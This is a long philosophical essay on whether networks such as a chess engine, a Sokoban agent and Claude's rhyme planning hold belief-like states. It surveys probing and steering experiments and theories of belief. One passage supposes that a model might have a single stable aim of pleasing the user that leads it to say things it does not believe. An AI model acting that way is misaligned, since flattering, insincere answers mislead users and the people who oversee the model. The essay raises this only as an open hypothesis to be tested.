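A state that represents a future word might be neither a belief nor an intention. People recognise the word "nurse" faster when they have just read "doctor", which psychologists call priming. They haven't planned to say "nurse", and they don't expect to hear it. Perhaps "carrot" and the sound of "grab it" similarly make "rabbit" more active in Claude, which raises the probability of "rabbit" and of words that often appear with it. If so, the state has no direction of fit, because it could be neither mistaken nor unfulfilled.

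Several findings fit this explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the features for a coming word seem simply to represent that word and are not specific to planning. When Qwen-3 models were steered with these features, they often wrote the word but seldom wrote "a" or "an", so steering can make a word more likely without making the model prepare for it. Claude also ended a line with "green", which didn't rhyme, and this looks more like the effect of an overactive word feature than a poet's choice.

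The delay is harder to explain by priming. Claude represented "rabbit" at the line break but wrote it only at the end of the next line, whereas a primed word might appear as soon as it makes sense. A defender of the priming explanation could answer that Claude needs a rhyme only at the end of the line, and then picks the most active word with the right sound. Association with "rabbit" could also produce related words, such as "starving", earlier in the line.

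The choice of articles is harder to explain in this way. "Lawyer" and "attorney" mean nearly the same thing and have similar associations, but one takes "a" and the other "an". Kim and Lee could usually switch the article by changing only how a model represented the start of the word after it. That looks like preparation for a particular word, though only one word ahead.

Researchers could run a similar test in verse by injecting "mouse" in one trial and "mice" in another. Through association, both should make words like "cheese" and "traps" more likely to appear in the line. If Claude also wrote "a hungry" before "mouse" and "three hungry" before "mice", the injected state would be doing more than priming related words.

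### Keeping the fact and changing the aim

Belief and intention respond differently when a person's aims change. A belief can stay the same but lead to the opposite action, as it does for the grandmaster who wants to let a child win. An intention to sacrifice the knight leads to the same action for as long as she keeps it, but she will normally drop it when it no longer suits her aims.

Stalnaker's definition, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes as an example of *dispositionalism*, implies that this difference matters. Dispositionalists hold that someone's beliefs depend on how she would behave in a range of possible circumstances, as well as on how she behaves now. An experiment with a single aim covers only a small part of that range.

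For a network, the test would be to fix the state that represents some fact, change the aim, and see whether the action changes to suit. Take the chess position in which the queen can give mate by capturing on h7, and suppose that the same network could play either to win or to lose. If the feature for defended squares works as a belief, its effect on the choice of move should reverse:

| What the network represents | Aim: win | Aim: lose |
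|---|---|---|
| A rook defends h7 | Avoid the capture | Capture |
| No rook defends h7 | Capture | Avoid the capture |

For an aim *g*, one can measure the effect of the representation as

Δ(*g*) = P(capture | defended, *g*) − P(capture | undefended, *g*).

A belief should make Δ negative when the network plays to win and positive when it plays to lose. Lin and colleagues' edit made the capture less likely, which matches the prediction for playing to win. An intention to capture, or a primed capture, would make the capture more likely under both aims.

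It is difficult to change the aim without changing anything else, because Leela only plays to win. Researchers could retrain only its last layers to lose, but those layers might then learn a new use for the feature, so the result might not show whether the network already had the right dispositions. It would be better to train a network from the start to pursue whichever aim its input specifies.

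The Othello experiments suggest that the same facts about a board can matter in different ways for different aims. Li and colleagues trained a second network on championship games, in which people were trying to win. The first network's choice of move depended almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal, while the second's also depended on many others. But the two networks were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't hold the representation of the board constant.

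Okcu and colleagues' work on the belief-action gap comes close in a different way, but their model always had the same goal, so they could not test whether the same belief would lead to different actions under different goals.

We can give a language model a new aim in words, but it is hard to be sure the model has adopted it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can make reasonable guesses about an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but know much less about what drives a language model might have, if any. In conversation, there is also no sharp line between what a model does and what it says. An instruction avoids some of this uncertainty if anyone can check in the text whether the model followed it.

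Researchers could run such a test using rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, the state at the line break often controls the rhyme. Researchers could give the model a first line ending in "fright" and replace that state with one saved from a line ending in "fear". They would do this once with an instruction to rhyme the second line with the first, and once with an instruction not to. If the state works as an intention to use the "fear" sound, or merely primes it, words like "appear" should become more likely under both instructions. If the state instead records how the first line ended, the model should write "appear" when told to rhyme and avoid it when told not to. When told not to rhyme, it might even break the instruction by ending the second line in "night", because it had a false record of the first line.

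## What must a belief do besides steer one choice?

Suppose a chess network could play either to win or to lose, and its feature for defended squares affected its moves in the right way under both aims. The feature would then guide action much as a belief does, but it could guide only chess moves. A person who believes that a rook defends h7 can also use that belief to explain the position to a friend or work out that the rook isn't free to leave. Many philosophers think a belief must be usable in these other ways, and some also require it to respond to evidence or to count as a mistake if it is false.

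### Four standards for a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like state in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Such a state would mark sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and would help determine what the model writes. They want it to play the role of belief inside the model and to be useful to people trying to understand the model.

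*Accuracy* requires that most sentences the model marks as true be true, at least on subjects where we would expect it to know the answers. Beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and true beliefs do that best. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that the speakers are right about whether it is raining, though not about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on false text could reasonably believe falsehoods. They decided against it because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

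A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it has found a model's beliefs. On a list of settled facts, nearly all the true sentences are also easy to check online, so the probe may have found either truth or the combination of being true and easy to check.

*Coherence* means that the marks should fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was a French author, it should also believe that both are true and reject the denial of either. It should give the same mark to rewordings of a claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Theories of rational belief require this, and without it we couldn't say how the model takes the world to be. Researchers can test coherence even where they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and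 "odd" should add up to one. However, a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

*Uniformity* means that one method of reading the marks should work for cities, numbers and any other subject. It mainly benefits researchers, who could then read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. In experiments by Marks and Tegmark, the direction that separated true from false sentences about cities differed between affirmative and negative sentences.

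*Use* requires the model to tend to use the marks as one uses beliefs when it works out what to write. This standard is closest to the action-guiding role, and Herrmann and Levinstein include it because everyday psychology and decision theory treat beliefs as guides to action.

All four standards come in degrees. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and there is no threshold at which a state becomes a belief. The better a state meets the standards, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

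### Making a belief false and watching the answers

The test for use assumes that true beliefs should make a model better at its task, whatever the task is. Researchers therefore push the state that marks a sentence as true towards "false" and check whether the model does worse. In one imagined case, a customer who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. The model recommends the $50 one. The experimenter then pushes the model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", and the model recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper".

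That answer would be good evidence, because a person with the same false belief would make the same mistake. But Herrmann and Levinstein require only a systematic decline in performance, which many kinds of damage would cause. A decline alone would show that the model uses the state without showing that the state guides it.

They also explain why the test is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should follow that word with "is" instead of "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is trying to do, and nobody has a good overall account of the algorithm a language model uses to decide what to write.

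### Beliefs that combine

A state can guide behaviour reliably and still be cut off from most of what a person thinks. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) describes experiments in which each eye sees a copy of the same random dot pattern. When the experimenter shifts part of one copy sideways, that part seems to float in front of or behind the rest. Some state in the visual system must register the shift, but it leads only to beliefs about how things look. A person who learned of the shift from an instrument could combine that belief with almost anything else she believed.

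Grammar works the same way. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that English has the rule, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken. You won't draw that conclusion if your language system merely stores the rule, even though you rely on it whenever you speak.

Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help support almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. States such as the stored rule are *subdoxastic*, meaning that they help produce beliefs without being beliefs. One of his examples is especially relevant to networks. Men in a study by Hess preferred a photograph that had been retouched to enlarge a woman's pupils, but couldn't say what was different about it. Information about the pupils evidently affected their preference. Yet if one of them had also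 noticed that her earlobes were larger in that picture, he probably wouldn't have combined the two and concluded that several of her features were enlarged.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that seeing involves inference, starting with the stimulation of the retina. If only beliefs can take part in inference, the early states of vision must be beliefs too. Stich accepts that vision may involve inference but rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part. The two kinds of state he distinguishes would still behave differently, whatever we called them.

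A more troubling objection is that human attitudes may not meet Stich's standard very well either. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the attitudes people put into words are less sophisticated than they seem, while those that show only in behaviour are more sophisticated than they seem. Both kinds are imperfectly integrated with the rest of a person's thinking. A strict version of the standard might therefore exclude many ordinary beliefs.

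Gareth Evans made a related demand, called the generality constraint, about the parts of a thought. Someone who can think that the rook is trapped and that the bishop is safe should also be able to think that the rook is safe and that the bishop is trapped. If she can't, we have little reason to say that her thoughts contain separate ideas of the rook and of being trapped.

In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers objects that the strong version of this constraint describes something special about people. We can combine any two concepts because we can suppose things freely, as a child does when she pretends that a banana is a telephone. Supposing is useful only to a creature that already has beliefs and plans, so it can't be what makes belief possible. Carruthers therefore requires only that each concept can combine with some others. *The generality of particular thought* also rejects two arguments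 for the strong version and defends a weaker version.

Some language models show this kind of generality in limited areas. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. Even when all the worked examples used northerly or easterly directions, the model could give southerly and westerly answers. It seems to have represented the four directions as a system.

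### Evidence and truth

If you believe there is coffee made and then see that the pot is empty, you stop believing it. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that every belief must be open to revision in this way. The argument has two premises:

1. Anyone who has strong evidence against a belief is rationally obliged to revise it, unless some other obligation outweighs this one.
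2. Nobody can be rationally obliged to revise a state that she is unable to revise with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.

It follows that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it, though she needn't be strongly inclined to revise it or able to do so at will.

Helton considers the case of Sheryl, who learned from good evidence that her local market is on Fridays. A small brain injury then leaves her unable to change her mind about this, even after the market moves to Sundays. She still turns up every Friday and tells anyone who asks that the market is that day. Her state guides action as well as most beliefs do, which is a reason to think she believes the market is on Fridays.

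Helton denies that Sheryl has a belief, partly because pretence can also guide action. A person pretending to be an elephant swings an arm like a trunk without believing that she has a trunk. The comparison is weak because Sheryl doesn't seem to be pretending. The stronger argument is that if Sheryl did have a belief, rationality would require her to do something she can't do. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that rationality can demand the impossible.

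Helton's view seems to count against language models having beliefs, because users normally talk to a model whose parameters no longer change. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* replies that a model can still change its activations in response to new information in a conversation. That would allow a model's temporary representations to be beliefs, but not the information stored in its parameters. Retraining wouldn't make that information a belief, at least if retraining counts as giving the model new mechanisms or skills.

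*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that a belief be judged by whether it is true. You can imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, and nothing has gone wrong, but if you believe it, your belief is defective even if it gives you confidence in the kitchen.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no internal states held to a standard of truth, because training shapes its states to help with prediction. If the model represents the world in a way that is simpler than the truth but predicts the text just as well, the representation does its job despite being false. Even an accurate internal model of the world would therefore not consist of beliefs. This could change if the model were further trained with rewards for truthful answers, given a camera, or trained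 on text chosen for its truth. But they acknowledge that human raters can reward only what the raters themselves think is true.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject arguments that infer how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people came to track the truth about many things. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that a state can track the truth without having truth as its standard. They would then need to explain how human beliefs acquired that standard from a process that didn't reward truth for its own sake. If the explanation is that true beliefs were useful, it might also apply to a network's states.

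### How the three planned futures compare

Herrmann and Levinstein designed their standards for representations of whether sentences are true, so the standards need some adapting for chess and Sokoban. Here, accuracy means that a state matches what happens, coherence means that the parts of the represented future are consistent with each other, and uniformity means that one method of reading the state works across many positions or poems. The table summarizes the main experiments on Leela's state for the third move, the Sokoban agent's routes and Claude's planned rhymes.

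| Demand | Leela's third move | Sokoban route | Planned rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Shown in selected puzzles | Shown | Rate unknown |
| Coherence | Not tested | Mostly shown | Mixed |
| Uniformity | Partly shown | Shown within the game | Partly shown |
| Use | Shown, but not with a new move | Shown with new routes | Shown with new words |
| Wide inference | Not shown | Only between routes | Not tested |
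| Recombination | Not tested | Shown for directions and squares | Unclear |
| Revision | Unclear | Shown in a few levels | Not tested |
| Truth as standard | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

**Accuracy.** Probes can reliably read the Sokoban routes and, in the selected puzzles, Leela's third move. Claude's success rate with injected words doesn't show how often it ends a line with a word it represented without injection.

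Accuracy also means less for these states than for beliefs about the world. If a state makes the agent push a box right, it will usually match what the box does. Herrmann and Levinstein value accuracy because true beliefs explain success, but here the plan's success explains the state's accuracy. A better measure would be how often the agent is right about things it doesn't control, such as whether a route is blocked.

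The Sokoban agent shows the most coherence. It changed a box's route to suit the corridor entrance the agent was going to walk through, and it usually resolves conflicts between competing routes.

Claude represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the same line break. Both can be candidates for the last word, but they would conflict if each were a firm belief about it. When "green" was injected, Claude wrote towards it even though it didn't rhyme, so the injected ending didn't have to fit the rest of the couplet. The chess experiments didn't check whether the represented rook move fits Leela's other representations, such as which squares the enemy defends.

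**Uniformity.** A single kind of probe works on thousands of chess puzzles, though the evidence for lookahead is weaker in some types of position. The Sokoban agent uses the same activation directions everywhere on the board. Researchers found planned words in only some of Claude's poems. None of these results shows the uniformity across subjects that Herrmann and Levinstein wanted.

Leela's state passes the looser test for use. The Sokoban routes and Claude's rhymes are the only cases where researchers have also shown guidance, which they did by inserting new content. The rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3 32B fails even the looser test.

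The corridor experiment comes closest to the wide inference Stich has in mind, because a state about where the agent will walk altered a state about where a box will go. But both states are about routes and serve the same task. In chess, damaging the third-move state also lowered Leela's estimate of its chance of winning, which is only weak evidence of wider use.

Claude could in principle use a planned rhyme much more widely, because it can answer questions. Researchers could stop it at the line break and ask whether the next line will end in "mouse". Hofweber and colleagues suggest a way to measure its confidence in a claim *p*:

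cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Here as(*p*) is the total probability of answers that agree that *p*, such as "yes" or "sure", and ds(*p*) is the total for answers that disagree. If the model gives 54 per cent to agreement, 6 per cent to disagreement and the rest to evasive answers, its confidence is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90 per cent. The researchers could inject "mouse" and see whether the model's confidence about the coming line rises. As a control, they should ask whether the *first* line ended in "mouse", because the injected word might make Claude say yes to any question about mice. If only its confidence about the coming line rose, the same state would be affecting both what Claude reports and the line it writes.

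**Recombination.** The Sokoban agent can represent any of four directions at any square, and researchers can insert a chosen direction at a chosen square. That satisfies Carruthers's weaker version of the generality constraint, at least for this small set of contents. The probe for Leela's third move reads only the square where a piece will land, so it can't show whether the network represents the piece and the square separately. The best evidence of recombination in chess concerns the present board. Lin and colleagues copied the feature for "defended by an enemy rook" to another square, and this had the expected effect.

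Claude's feature for "green" seems to represent a line's ending only because of where it is active, much as a pin on a map marks a place only by its position. Whether this counts as a thought with parts depends on how literally we take Evans's requirement.

The Sokoban agent revised its route each time researchers blocked it with a wall. It sometimes missed a new shortcut, but that matters less for Helton's test, because a shortcut isn't evidence that the old route won't work.

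Leela is harder to judge, because it keeps no state between moves that it could revise. It could still correct a false state within a single pass, as the Othello network did, but the third-move experiments didn't test for this.

Researchers could let Claude plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and then write part of the line themselves. If they wrote "His hunger had become a nasty", "habit" would make much better sense than "rabbit" as the next word. If the internal state for "rabbit" faded before Claude reached the end of the line, that would be some evidence that Claude had revised its plan.

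**Truth.** Training didn't reward Leela or the Sokoban agent for truth as such. Both networks receive an accurate description of the board, a little like the camera in Hofweber and colleagues' account. But this matters mainly for how they represent the board. A state about what the network will do may need to be judged as an intention rather than a belief. Nobody has shown that training for truthfulness shaped how Claude represents a coming rhyme.

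### Is a state locked inside one skill a belief?

Leela's third-move state meets some of these demands, but it can help only to choose a move or estimate a result. That suggests a general argument against calling it a belief:

1. A belief can contribute to many different inferences and actions, given suitable further beliefs and aims.
2. Leela's third-move state can contribute only to playing chess.
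3. So the state isn't a belief.

Stich's examples support the first premise. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) also supports it, by arguing that a mind made entirely of separate special-purpose systems couldn't combine its concepts freely, and so couldn't have conceptual thought. Leela's network would be an extreme case, since it amounts to one such system and nothing else.

The usual reply is that animals and infants have beliefs, but with a much narrower range of uses than an adult's. Carruthers argues that honeybees have such beliefs. Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to fly to a feeder, released them somewhere else and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction they would have taken from the hive. After circling for a while, some flew straight to the feeder, which required working out a new direction from wherever they were. Carruthers takes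 this as strong evidence that bees have something like a map.

Bees also seem to check what other bees tell them against this map. Gould and Gould trained some bees to visit a boat in the middle of a lake and others to visit a spot on the shore, equally far from the hive. When the researchers made the sugar at both places much richer, both groups danced at the hive to show where it was. Many bees flew to the shore, but none flew to the boat. More bees flew to the boat as the researchers moved it towards the far shore, so they weren't simply afraid of crossing water. They seem to have combined the direction in the dance with their own information about the lake.

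In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) replies that nobody has shown that bees meet the generality constraint, or that they have distinct concepts at all. The evidence about infants is less open to this objection. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) argues that people are born with some conceptual representations as well as sensory ones, and that their concepts change in kind as they grow up. If so, an infant can have concepts long before she can use them as an adult does.

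These cases make it implausible that a belief must be able to combine with almost any other. But they give little support to the claim that Leela has beliefs, because a belief can be narrow in its subject or in how many uses it has. A bee's map covers only the area around its hive, but the bee can use it to fly home, find a feeder and apparently judge another bee's dance. Carruthers argues that these can't all be separate skills, because each would have to repeat the same demanding calculations. Leela's third-move state has both a narrow subject and hardly more than one use.

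The Sokoban agent falls between a bee and the Australian digger wasp, which Carruthers uses as a contrast. The wasp builds an elaborate tower over its nest in a fixed series of steps. It doesn't adjust if an experimenter buries the tower in sand, and it can't make even a small repair. The Sokoban agent does adjust when a wall blocks its route, and one represented route can affect both where it walks and which other boxes it moves. But it does all this for a single aim, whereas bees forage, return home and choose new nest sites.

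A language model can produce text on almost any topic, so its states could have many uses, but researchers have tested most of the relevant states in only one or two tasks.

### Representation without steady action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also conclude that the case for belief is incomplete, but are much more confident about representation than about action. They find good evidence that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. Models have states that carry information, affect behaviour and support sensible reasoning. In some areas, such as colour, the relations between these states also resemble those between the things they represent. Training selects states that help the model succeed, which is enough like natural selection to give those states functions.

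A model can perform well with a patchy internal picture of the world. Vafa and colleagues tested models on games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that the coherence of this picture varied among models that passed the standard tests.

Having beliefs also requires dispositions to act, and the paper considers two views of what this involves. *Interpretationists* think that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by beliefs and desires. *Representationalists* also require internal states that play the right roles. Being able to act only by writing text isn't a serious obstacle on either view, since a person with the same limit could still have beliefs. Text also allows fairly complex strategies. For example, in a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers if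 it had already played the other role.

Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a steady aim guided by steady beliefs. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or the model might have a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say different things it doesn't believe. They consider the evidence inconclusive and want researchers to test whether a model's strategies persist when the prompt changes.

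Lindsey and colleagues' work on rhyme (2025) suggests that a state can shape several words in a row, though it covers only one line at a time. The grid-crossing model that Okcu and colleagues (2026) studied was less consistent, since it walked into walls that it could identify correctly in separate runs. Treating each conversation as a separate agent would explain this, because the agent that identified the wall wasn't the one that walked into it. But that view makes beliefs very short-lived, and it would be hard to defend if the model also walked into walls it had identified in the same conversation. Researchers could test for this by asking the model about a wall, letting it choose a move, and then asking again in different words, all within one conversation.

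## Does belief require an inner planner at all?

The experiments on chess, Sokoban and rhyme test a network's activations for beliefs. Some philosophers would look at its behaviour instead, because they think that to have a belief is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in a certain way. On their view, a network could have beliefs whether or not anything inside it plans.

### An inner state or a pattern of behaviour

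*Representationalists* think that a belief is an inner state with content and the right causal powers. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, in a passage that *AI Wellbeing* quotes, said that a psychological theory is about beliefs and desires if it describes states that meet three conditions:

1. They have content that we can compare with the world, as when we ask whether a belief is true.
2. They have causal powers.
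3. The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them.

One such generalisation is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Probing and editing activations can give direct evidence about the first two conditions. Evidence of planning is relevant to the third, because a planner chooses its actions for their expected results. But a thirsty person who sees a glass of water and reaches for it also fits the generalisation, and she needn't compare sequences of future actions to do so, so Fodor's conditions require an inner state but not an inner planner.

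*Interpretationists*, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, think that a system has beliefs if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett adds that this treatment must explain the system's behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. That excludes a thermometer, which we can understand well without attributing beliefs to it.

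Dispositionalists such as Stalnaker also consider how someone would behave in other circumstances. Eric Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences, and treats a creature with only some of the dispositions typical of a belief as a borderline case of believing. On his account, the language model that could say where a wall was but walked into it anyway would be a borderline case at best.

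*AI Wellbeing* points out that some of these accounts require little for belief. Under Stalnaker's account, even a simple agent trained with rewards could have beliefs, provided it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. The Sokoban agent does that, so it would have beliefs about its boxes and walls however it found its moves. Guez and colleagues' behavioural results would then be enough to support belief, without looking for routes in the activations.

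### The queen that comes out early

Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, recalls that the philosopher W. V. Quine considered talk of belief indispensable in daily life but no basis for real science. Fodor thought it could be one, because he believed that some inner states really do match our everyday descriptions of beliefs.

In an earlier review of Fodor's work, Dennett gave an example that seems to count against this. The designer of a chess program had complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could use it to predict how the program would play. Yet the program contained no explicit rule about moving its queen early. It represented many other things about chess, and the early queen moves resulted from their combined effect. Dennett uses the example to argue that we can correctly say what a system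 thinks even when no particular state inside it has that content.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a similar case. A chess program that searches through moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside and opens a line for another, and opponents can learn to expect them. But the program may have no general representation of discovered attacks, because each one comes out of a separate search. A probe for that tactic might then fail even though the program often plays it.

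Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory requires an explicit representation only when a thought helps cause other thoughts or actions. The rules by which a mind works can be built into it without being among its thoughts. On this view, "it should get its queen out early" describes how the program works, while its representation of a particular threat might still be a belief.

The reply fits what researchers have found in Leela. The network tends to play safe, and one could say that it thinks it should protect its king, but nobody has found a state with that content. On Fodor's view, however, Leela can believe that a rook defends h7 only if it has a state that represents the defence and affects its choice of move, and Lin and colleagues found such a state.

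### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the behavioural views with a hypothetical machine. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour, and the machine stores them all. Whenever someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. The machine could talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but it would only be retrieving what the programmers had written. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour. If he is right, the same should hold for belief.

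The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that a table of GPT-3's responses to every possible input would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A rough calculation shows how quickly the table grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs only 18 tokens long is

50,000¹⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁴,

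while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that can hold a long conversation on any subject must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole answers.

This doesn't refute Block, whose argument needs only a machine we can conceive of. But it does mean we can keep judging by behaviour in everyday life, because we will never meet a machine that passes in this way. However, a real system could rely on stored answers for part of what it does, as a chess network might in familiar positions, and looking inside would help to show this.

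### Agents that write their beliefs down

Some AI systems have states with explicit, readable content. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with a program and files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans. Their main example comes from Park and colleagues (2023), whose agents live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. It records its observations as English sentences in a long file called the memory stream. The language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which also goes into the file.

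One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their suggestions into its plans. Without the goal, it would be hard to explain what those conversations had in common, so an interpretationist has good reason to attribute a desire for the party to the agent. A representationalist can point out that the sentences in the agent's file can be true or false and help to cause what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents satisfy Fodor's conditions, and that nearly all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs. One possible exception is *psychofunctionalism*, which defines belief by its role in the best scientific theory of human thinking. A language agent may work too differently from a person to have states that fit that role.

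The test for guidance is easy to run on a language agent. A researcher can edit a sentence in the agent's memory so that it falsely says the party is on Thursday, then see whether the agent turns up on Thursday. But the sentence affects the agent only through the language model that reads it, and the model might ignore it, misread it or already contain information that contradicts it. A diary also contains sentences that change what its owner does, but most people would say that her beliefs are in her head and that the diary reminds her of them. If the agent's memory is like a diary, we still have to ask whether the model has beliefs.

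### An unknown aim leaves the belief open

On behavioural views, a model's beliefs depend on what it does and what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes desires, beliefs and actions as a triangle in which any two help us infer the third. If a dog is hungry and runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. With a language model, we often know only the actions.

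Suppose a language model is playing Werewolf, a party game in which one player is secretly the werewolf and the others try to find out who. The model votes to eliminate Anna. If its goal is for the villagers to win, it probably believes that Anna is the werewolf. If its goal is for the werewolf to win, it probably believes that she isn't. If it is writing a story about a foolish villager, the vote may not be evidence of what it believes. All three accounts fit the vote, and watching more votes may not show which is right unless we know the model's goal.

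The paper compares the claim that every model aims to do what its training rewarded, such as predicting text accurately, to the claim that every animal aims to maximise its reproductive fitness. The claim about animals doesn't tell us what a particular animal wants when it crosses a field.

Even when we know someone's aim, we may not be able to settle exactly what they believe. Someone who says that he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The paper's example is about people, so this kind of vagueness is no reason to deny that language models have beliefs. Not knowing a model's aim is a more serious problem, because it can leave open whether the model believes something or the opposite.

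### Sixteen questions and one number

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by telling the model what to aim for. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which tests whether attributing beliefs to language models helps predict what they do. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge from a patient's records whether to test for chronic kidney disease, decide from the transcript of a Werewolf game whether a certain player was the werewolf, and forecast which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result.

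For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions. Three asked in different ways how likely the model thought the event was, and one asked for a plain decision. The other 12 were decisions with stated rules, in three framings that called for the same choice. For a kidney patient, these might be:

- Order the test if the probability of disease is above 20 per cent.
- Decide whether to order it, given that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test.
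- Decide whether to take a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

If a win counts *r* times as much as a loss, or a missed case *r* times as much as a false alarm, the model should act when the probability of a win or a case exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). The researchers chose values of *r* that give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

They then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. The probability that the model says yes to decision *j* is given by

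ln(P / (1 − P)) = α_*j* + β_*j* · ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where β_*j* is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The two constants fix how high *z* has to be before the model tends to say yes and how sharply its answers change there. For example, if the threshold is 20 per cent and β_*j* is 2, the model says yes about 75 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3, and about 16 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1.

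The researchers estimated the constants from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. This couldn't work if the model's answers were unrelated.

For the most capable models, the researchers correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose answers still tended to rise with *z*, but only loosely. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

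A harder test was to predict answers when neither the framing, such as bets, nor the domain had been used in the estimates. Predictions remained accurate for the best models but became much less accurate for weaker ones. For the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice worded differently. The strongest models showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models may still have degrees of belief but be unable to turn them into consistent numbers, since their answers vary together.

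The study resembles the proposed chess test in which the fact stays the same and the aim changes. The patient's records stay the same while the stated costs change, and a capable model's choices shift roughly as they should. Changing the costs is a milder change of aim than switching from winning to losing, because a higher probability of disease always counts in favour of testing the patient.

The results are good evidence that capable models give coherent answers about uncertain events, but a simple device could do the same on a single test. A calculator that combined a patient's age and blood results into one number and compared it with the stated threshold would pass the kidney test almost perfectly. It couldn't judge Werewolf players, so the range of domains matters. Still, most people would hesitate to say that the calculator believes anything.

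Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Because the model answers each question separately, it may have no lasting state that corresponds to *z* and may judge the case afresh each time. Researchers could look for a direction in the activations that varies with *z*, shift the activations along it and ask all 16 questions again. If every answer changed as a change in *z* predicts, the pattern in the answers would have a single inner cause, and a representationalist would have a candidate for the belief.

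### What evidence of planning adds

For a representationalist, planning experiments can reveal the belief itself. If researchers edit an internal state and the action changes to suit the state's new content, that state meets two of Fodor's conditions. Failure to find any such state is evidence against the belief, though weak evidence if the search was limited. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* predicts that the question will become easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model but have much less evidence about its behaviour than about people's. Smolin and Wilder have since added to the behavioural evidence.

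For interpretationists and dispositionalists, planning is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief, but evidence of it can still help them in two ways.

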